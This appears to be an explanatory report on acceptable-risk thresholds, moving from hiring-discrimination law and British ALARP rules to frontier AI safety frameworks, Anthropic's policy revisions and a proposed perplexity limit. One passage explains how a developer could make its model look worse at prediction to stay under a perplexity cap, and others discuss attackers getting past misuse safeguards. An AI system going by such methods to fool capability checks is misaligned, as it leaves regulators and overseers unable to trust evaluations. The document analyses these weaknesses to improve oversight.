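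The 1978 guidelines require employers to look for alternatives as part of the study that shows a selection procedure is valid, but they generally require that study only when there is adverse impact. Although the four-fifths threshold was meant to direct enforcement, an employer whose ratio stays above it may therefore never look for a better procedure. Decision theorists object to satisficing because it allows this kind of needless loss, though here applicants bear the loss.

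The optimizer's curse affects this search too. Suppose an employer tests 100 models, each on a different sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and every model has a true gap of nine percentage points. The best-looking model will show a gap of only about 3.5 points by luck, so the employer has to check it on fresh data.

#### When a system is fair enough

Often no model is best in every way. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing software to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. Option B makes errors equally often for every group but makes slightly more errors overall than A. Option C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

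Bambauer and Zarsky complain that official guidance requires accuracy, equality and privacy without ranking them, so a critic can fault a system on any of the three. They argue that developers should make trade-offs among these goals deliberately, and that a system whose developer has done so should count as fair enough where the law sets no priority.

Bambauer and Zarsky do not excuse needless unfairness. One of their examples is software that used patients' past medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had often received less treatment for the same illness, so the software rated them as healthier than they were and steered doctors towards offering them less care. A better proxy could have reduced this bias without making the system less fair in other ways. Here, their view leads to the same result as the duty to use a less discriminatory alternative. The results would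 differ if model B were slightly less accurate than model A, because Bambauer and Zarsky would let a developer choose either one after proper thought.

Their standard gives developers more certainty, but "well-considered" describes how a developer made a decision, not how much harm followed. A developer could write down a plausible reason for almost any choice. Compliance would be easier to check if developers had to record the accuracy and selection rates of each alternative they tested, so that an outsider could spot one that would have reduced harm without reducing accuracy.

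#### The federal position

The US government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal term for claims that don't depend on intent. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, and some states have their own laws. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed a nationwide collective action over claims that Workday's hiring software disadvantaged older applicants. Employers still have the duty, but enforcing it now depends more on applicants, who rarely see the software or the data they would need to find a better alternative.

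### Combining a number with a duty

How hard it is to enforce an open duty depends largely on who has to prove what. A regulator can enforce a limit of ten missed illnesses by counting the misses. To enforce a duty to do what is reasonable, someone must know what else the hospital could have done and what it would have cost. In US employment cases, the applicant has to show what the employer could have done instead. In British criminal cases about workplace safety, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The British approach makes more sense for AI systems, because a developer can test alternatives that outsiders don't know about.

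An open duty also becomes stricter when safety gets cheaper. Once the hospital can reread every scan for £150,000, ALARP probably requires it to do so, while a limit of ten stays the same until someone changes it. But a company planning a large investment may value a fixed limit, and the Taskforce's cases show how much companies can spend when they have to guess what a regulator will want.

A law can set a numerical limit to rule out the worst risks and also require cheap improvements below that limit, as British spaceflight rules do. According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a company that wants to launch rockets must take all reasonable steps to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the regulator must separately decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company therefore can't launch a very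 dangerous rocket just because nobody knows how to make it safer, or ignore a cheap safeguard because the rocket is already fairly safe.

A lower limit is harder to justify for AI systems than for nuclear sites. At a nuclear site it saves effort, and a risk of one in a million affects a limited number of neighbours. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users could keep each person's risk below that level and still cause hundreds of deaths a year, some of which a cheap change might prevent. If regulators want a level below which they stop asking questions, they could base it on total harm instead of individual risk, and require companies below it to report any inexpensive safeguard they chose not to use.

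## Risk thresholds for the most capable AI models

British nuclear inspectors use numerical limits on a person's yearly risk of death. The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish thresholds for catastrophic harm, as many of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But almost all of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and none gives an acceptable probability that the model will cause a catastrophe.

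### Risk and capability

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability thresholds for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework with those of other companies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for instance, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

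Suppose instead that a company sets a risk threshold. Its model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

(groups that try) × (share that get past the safeguards) × (increase in each group's chance of success)

If the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, the answer depends on the other two numbers:

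| Groups that try each year | Share that get past the safeguards | Added risk per year | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1 in 2,500 | Yes |
| 20 | 10% | 1 in 500 | No |
| 100 | 2% | 1 in 500 | No |

The model has the same abilities in every row, so a capability test would give the same result each time. This is the main weakness of capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside conditions, such as the number of attackers. Capability is also a poor proxy for harms that a performance test doesn't reveal, such as violations of people's rights.

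Developers still have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds. They can test a model's abilities before release, but nobody has reliable figures for how many groups will attempt an attack or how many will get past the safeguards.

### Commitment 4 of the EU code

The EU has a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, was drafted by experts who expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Commitment 4 of the chapter covers how a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.

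The company first defines tiers for each serious risk. These must be based on capabilities, though the company can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the evidence with its tiers. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

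The comparison must include a safety margin. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it completes a test attack in 50 per cent of attempts, and the company's current model succeeds in 15 per cent. If users of earlier models achieved twice the success rate that testers had found, and better tools are likely to double it again within a year, the company should plan for 60 per cent and treat the tier as reached. The code also requires the margin to allow for people getting around the safeguards.

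Setting such a margin is difficult. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling of its models. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced the figure with a more general requirement because it could not predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

Finally, the company decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If so, it can proceed. If not, or if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take further measures before proceeding. These include adding safeguards and reassessing the risks, and may include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

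The overall judgement matters because separate risks add up. If a model has four independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 250. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lack a method for combining risks, and often lack safety margins.

Commitment 4 of the code is a satisficing rule, since a company can proceed once it finds the risks acceptable, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep reducing risk as far as technically feasible. The code's preamble partly closes this gap, as it states that companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art measures. But each company sets its own risk tiers, so two companies could follow the code and reach opposite decisions about identical models.

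### How twelve companies define acceptable risk

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two more researchers checked the initial scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and the median was 18. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best provisions on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

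Scores for defining an acceptable level of risk were especially low. Meta got 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, while the other nine companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scored below 10. Several companies described the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company combined severity with probability to state how much risk it would accept.

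A definition of severe harm doesn't set a limit on risk unless it includes a probability. A model with a 1 in 10 chance per year of causing 5,000 deaths has an expected toll of 500 deaths a year, while for a model with a 1 in a million chance the figure is 0.005. Both could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

No company scored above 10 per cent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. Such a target might require that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. A developer can measure this success rate before release, unlike the probability of a catastrophe, so the difficulty of estimating rare events doesn't explain why companies leave out such targets.

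The scores are a limited measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks contained, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The finding about missing probabilities depends less on the scorers' judgement, because anyone can check it against the frameworks.

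The law may discourage companies from being more precise. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is easier to show that a company broke a numerical promise than a vague one.

### Thresholds that companies have changed

Some companies have loosened their thresholds as their models improved. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier version gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, while the new one referred only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates".

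A company might lower a standard to correct an earlier mistake or to make the standard easier to meet, as with the falling aspiration level Simon described. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if the model was far enough from the next capability threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what other companies did, and the 2026 rewrite ended that promise.

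The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying development if it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risks are contained, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures and its own don't match theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

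The argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

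Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since then. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If progress normally multiplies a measure of computing and efficiency by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81, the same as two normal years. In July 2026 the company clarified that the overall rate must rise. AI tools that only kept the rate steady, when it would otherwise have fallen by half, would not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may well continue, whereas this threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. The company concedes in the policy that this has been hard to define.

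Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold is also difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Marginal risk

Several frameworks allow a company to consider marginal risk, the risk its model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list baselines that developers have used, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

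If the baseline includes the latest models, it can rise with every release. Suppose existing AI models pose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, and a rule allows companies to release any model that raises the total by up to a tenth. After 25 releases, the risk could be almost eleven times as high, at about 1 in 920, even though every company followed the rule. If the baseline stayed at its original level, the total could not exceed 1.1 in 10,000.

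Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare marginal risk with a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That rule also uses a moving baseline, but unlike marginal risk it does not allow a small increase each time, so risk can only stay the same or fall.

Marginal risk is worth considering because withholding a new model may prevent little harm if attackers can already get the same help from another. The comparison of Waymo's taxis with human drivers uses similar reasoning, because it considers how many crashes would have happened without the taxis. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

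But each AI release can make the next one look less risky by comparison, whereas a new Waymo car doesn't make human drivers more dangerous. And if each company is allowed to relax its safeguards because a competitor has, they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

Anthropic's current policy deals with part of this problem. If the overall risk from AI is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare itself with competitors and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning more visible, but they don't limit the total risk.

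### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. The company had already treated Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, as reaching that threshold.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic compares this with a world with only the AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the danger more closely.

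In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Suppose a company uses a 100-point test, sets its threshold at 80 and starts preparing stronger safeguards when a model scores 70. If successive models score 50, 55 and 60 and the trend continues, preparation will start two models before the threshold is reached. If the next model instead jumps from 60 to 85, the company will learn that it needs the safeguards only after the model exists. It can still delay public release, but its own staff may already be using the model.

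The test is also only a proxy. Evaluators cannot safely have a team try to build a new biological weapon with a model's help, so they have to infer whether the model could help from its performance on safer tasks. A model could be better or worse at those tasks than at the dangerous work.

Even if Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.2 to have crossed the threshold, it would not automatically have stopped the release. Its plan for such a case is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. Compared with a rule requiring a pause, this plan gives the company less reason to interpret uncertain results in its own favour, but it also provides less protection if a model is correctly judged to have crossed the threshold.

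#### Who gets access

Much of the protection comes from controls on who can use the model and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want to use Mythos for research in these areas must apply for access.

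The safeguards also need a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as police face matching. A stricter threshold stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to cut false positives. The company continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. The reduction doesn't show how many of the newly answered requests are harmful. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how often the old and new safeguards miss dangerous requests.

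### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

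To calculate it, a tester runs the model through a passage and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For a passage of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

A model that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive words has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would be a minimum.

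Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that companies can calculate on the same text with little compute, without deciding which human jobs or skills matter most. It may also be easier to forecast than a model's ability to build a weapon.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

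Simple examples support all three objections. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 20 attempts, and a program can check its answers. Allowing the model 100 attempts raises its chance of finding at least one solution from 5 to 99 per cent, but its perplexity stays the same.

A company that wanted to stay within the limit could also make its model look worse at prediction. Suppose the model gives every correct next word a probability of 0.8, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. If the company adjusts the output so that each correct word gets 0.6, the perplexity rises to 1.67. The correct word still has the highest probability, so a user who always takes the most probable word would get the same output.

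Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as solving a problem, and can make the model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to keep improving its models. This would be bad for safety, because training against a flawed reward can lead to overoptimisation.

These objections are weaker if perplexity is one measure among several rather than the only limit. A limit that also covered performance on long tasks, with tools and repeated attempts, would be harder to avoid. It would still be a capability threshold, so companies would also need to agree on which safeguards are adequate at each level.

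### Who chooses the number

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people know when a model is getting close to one. They recommend Bayesian networks, which link the causes of a harm and assign probabilities to each link. Researchers can then update the estimate as evidence arrives. In the cyberattack example, a network could show how much the estimate depends on the number of attackers and on the safeguards, so researchers would know which figure is most worth investigating. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards.

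The main technical objection is false precision. In the first row of the cyberattack example, the estimated risk was 1 in 2,500. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 67,500. A company that reports only the central estimate will appear to be safely below its threshold of 1 in 1,000, even though the true risk could be above it.

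Even perfect estimates would leave a more political objection. Scientists may be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they cannot determine how large a chance other people should have to accept. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. The explanation is useful, but the people who might be harmed have no say in it, and the company profits if the answer is yes. Hardly any of the twelve companies had a process for getting public or expert advice on how much risk to accept.

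A company that releases a model with some chance of causing a catastrophe has accepted that chance, whether or not it states a number. Publishing the number at least lets people object to it, provided the company presents it as a decision about acceptable risk and not as a scientific finding.

Individual companies also can't set a sensible limit for the world by themselves. Suppose ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

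1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A limit that sounds cautious for one company therefore allows almost a one in ten chance over a decade. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Governments could likewise set a limit on the total risk from AI and divide it among developers, who would have to show how their capability tests and safeguards keep them within their share.
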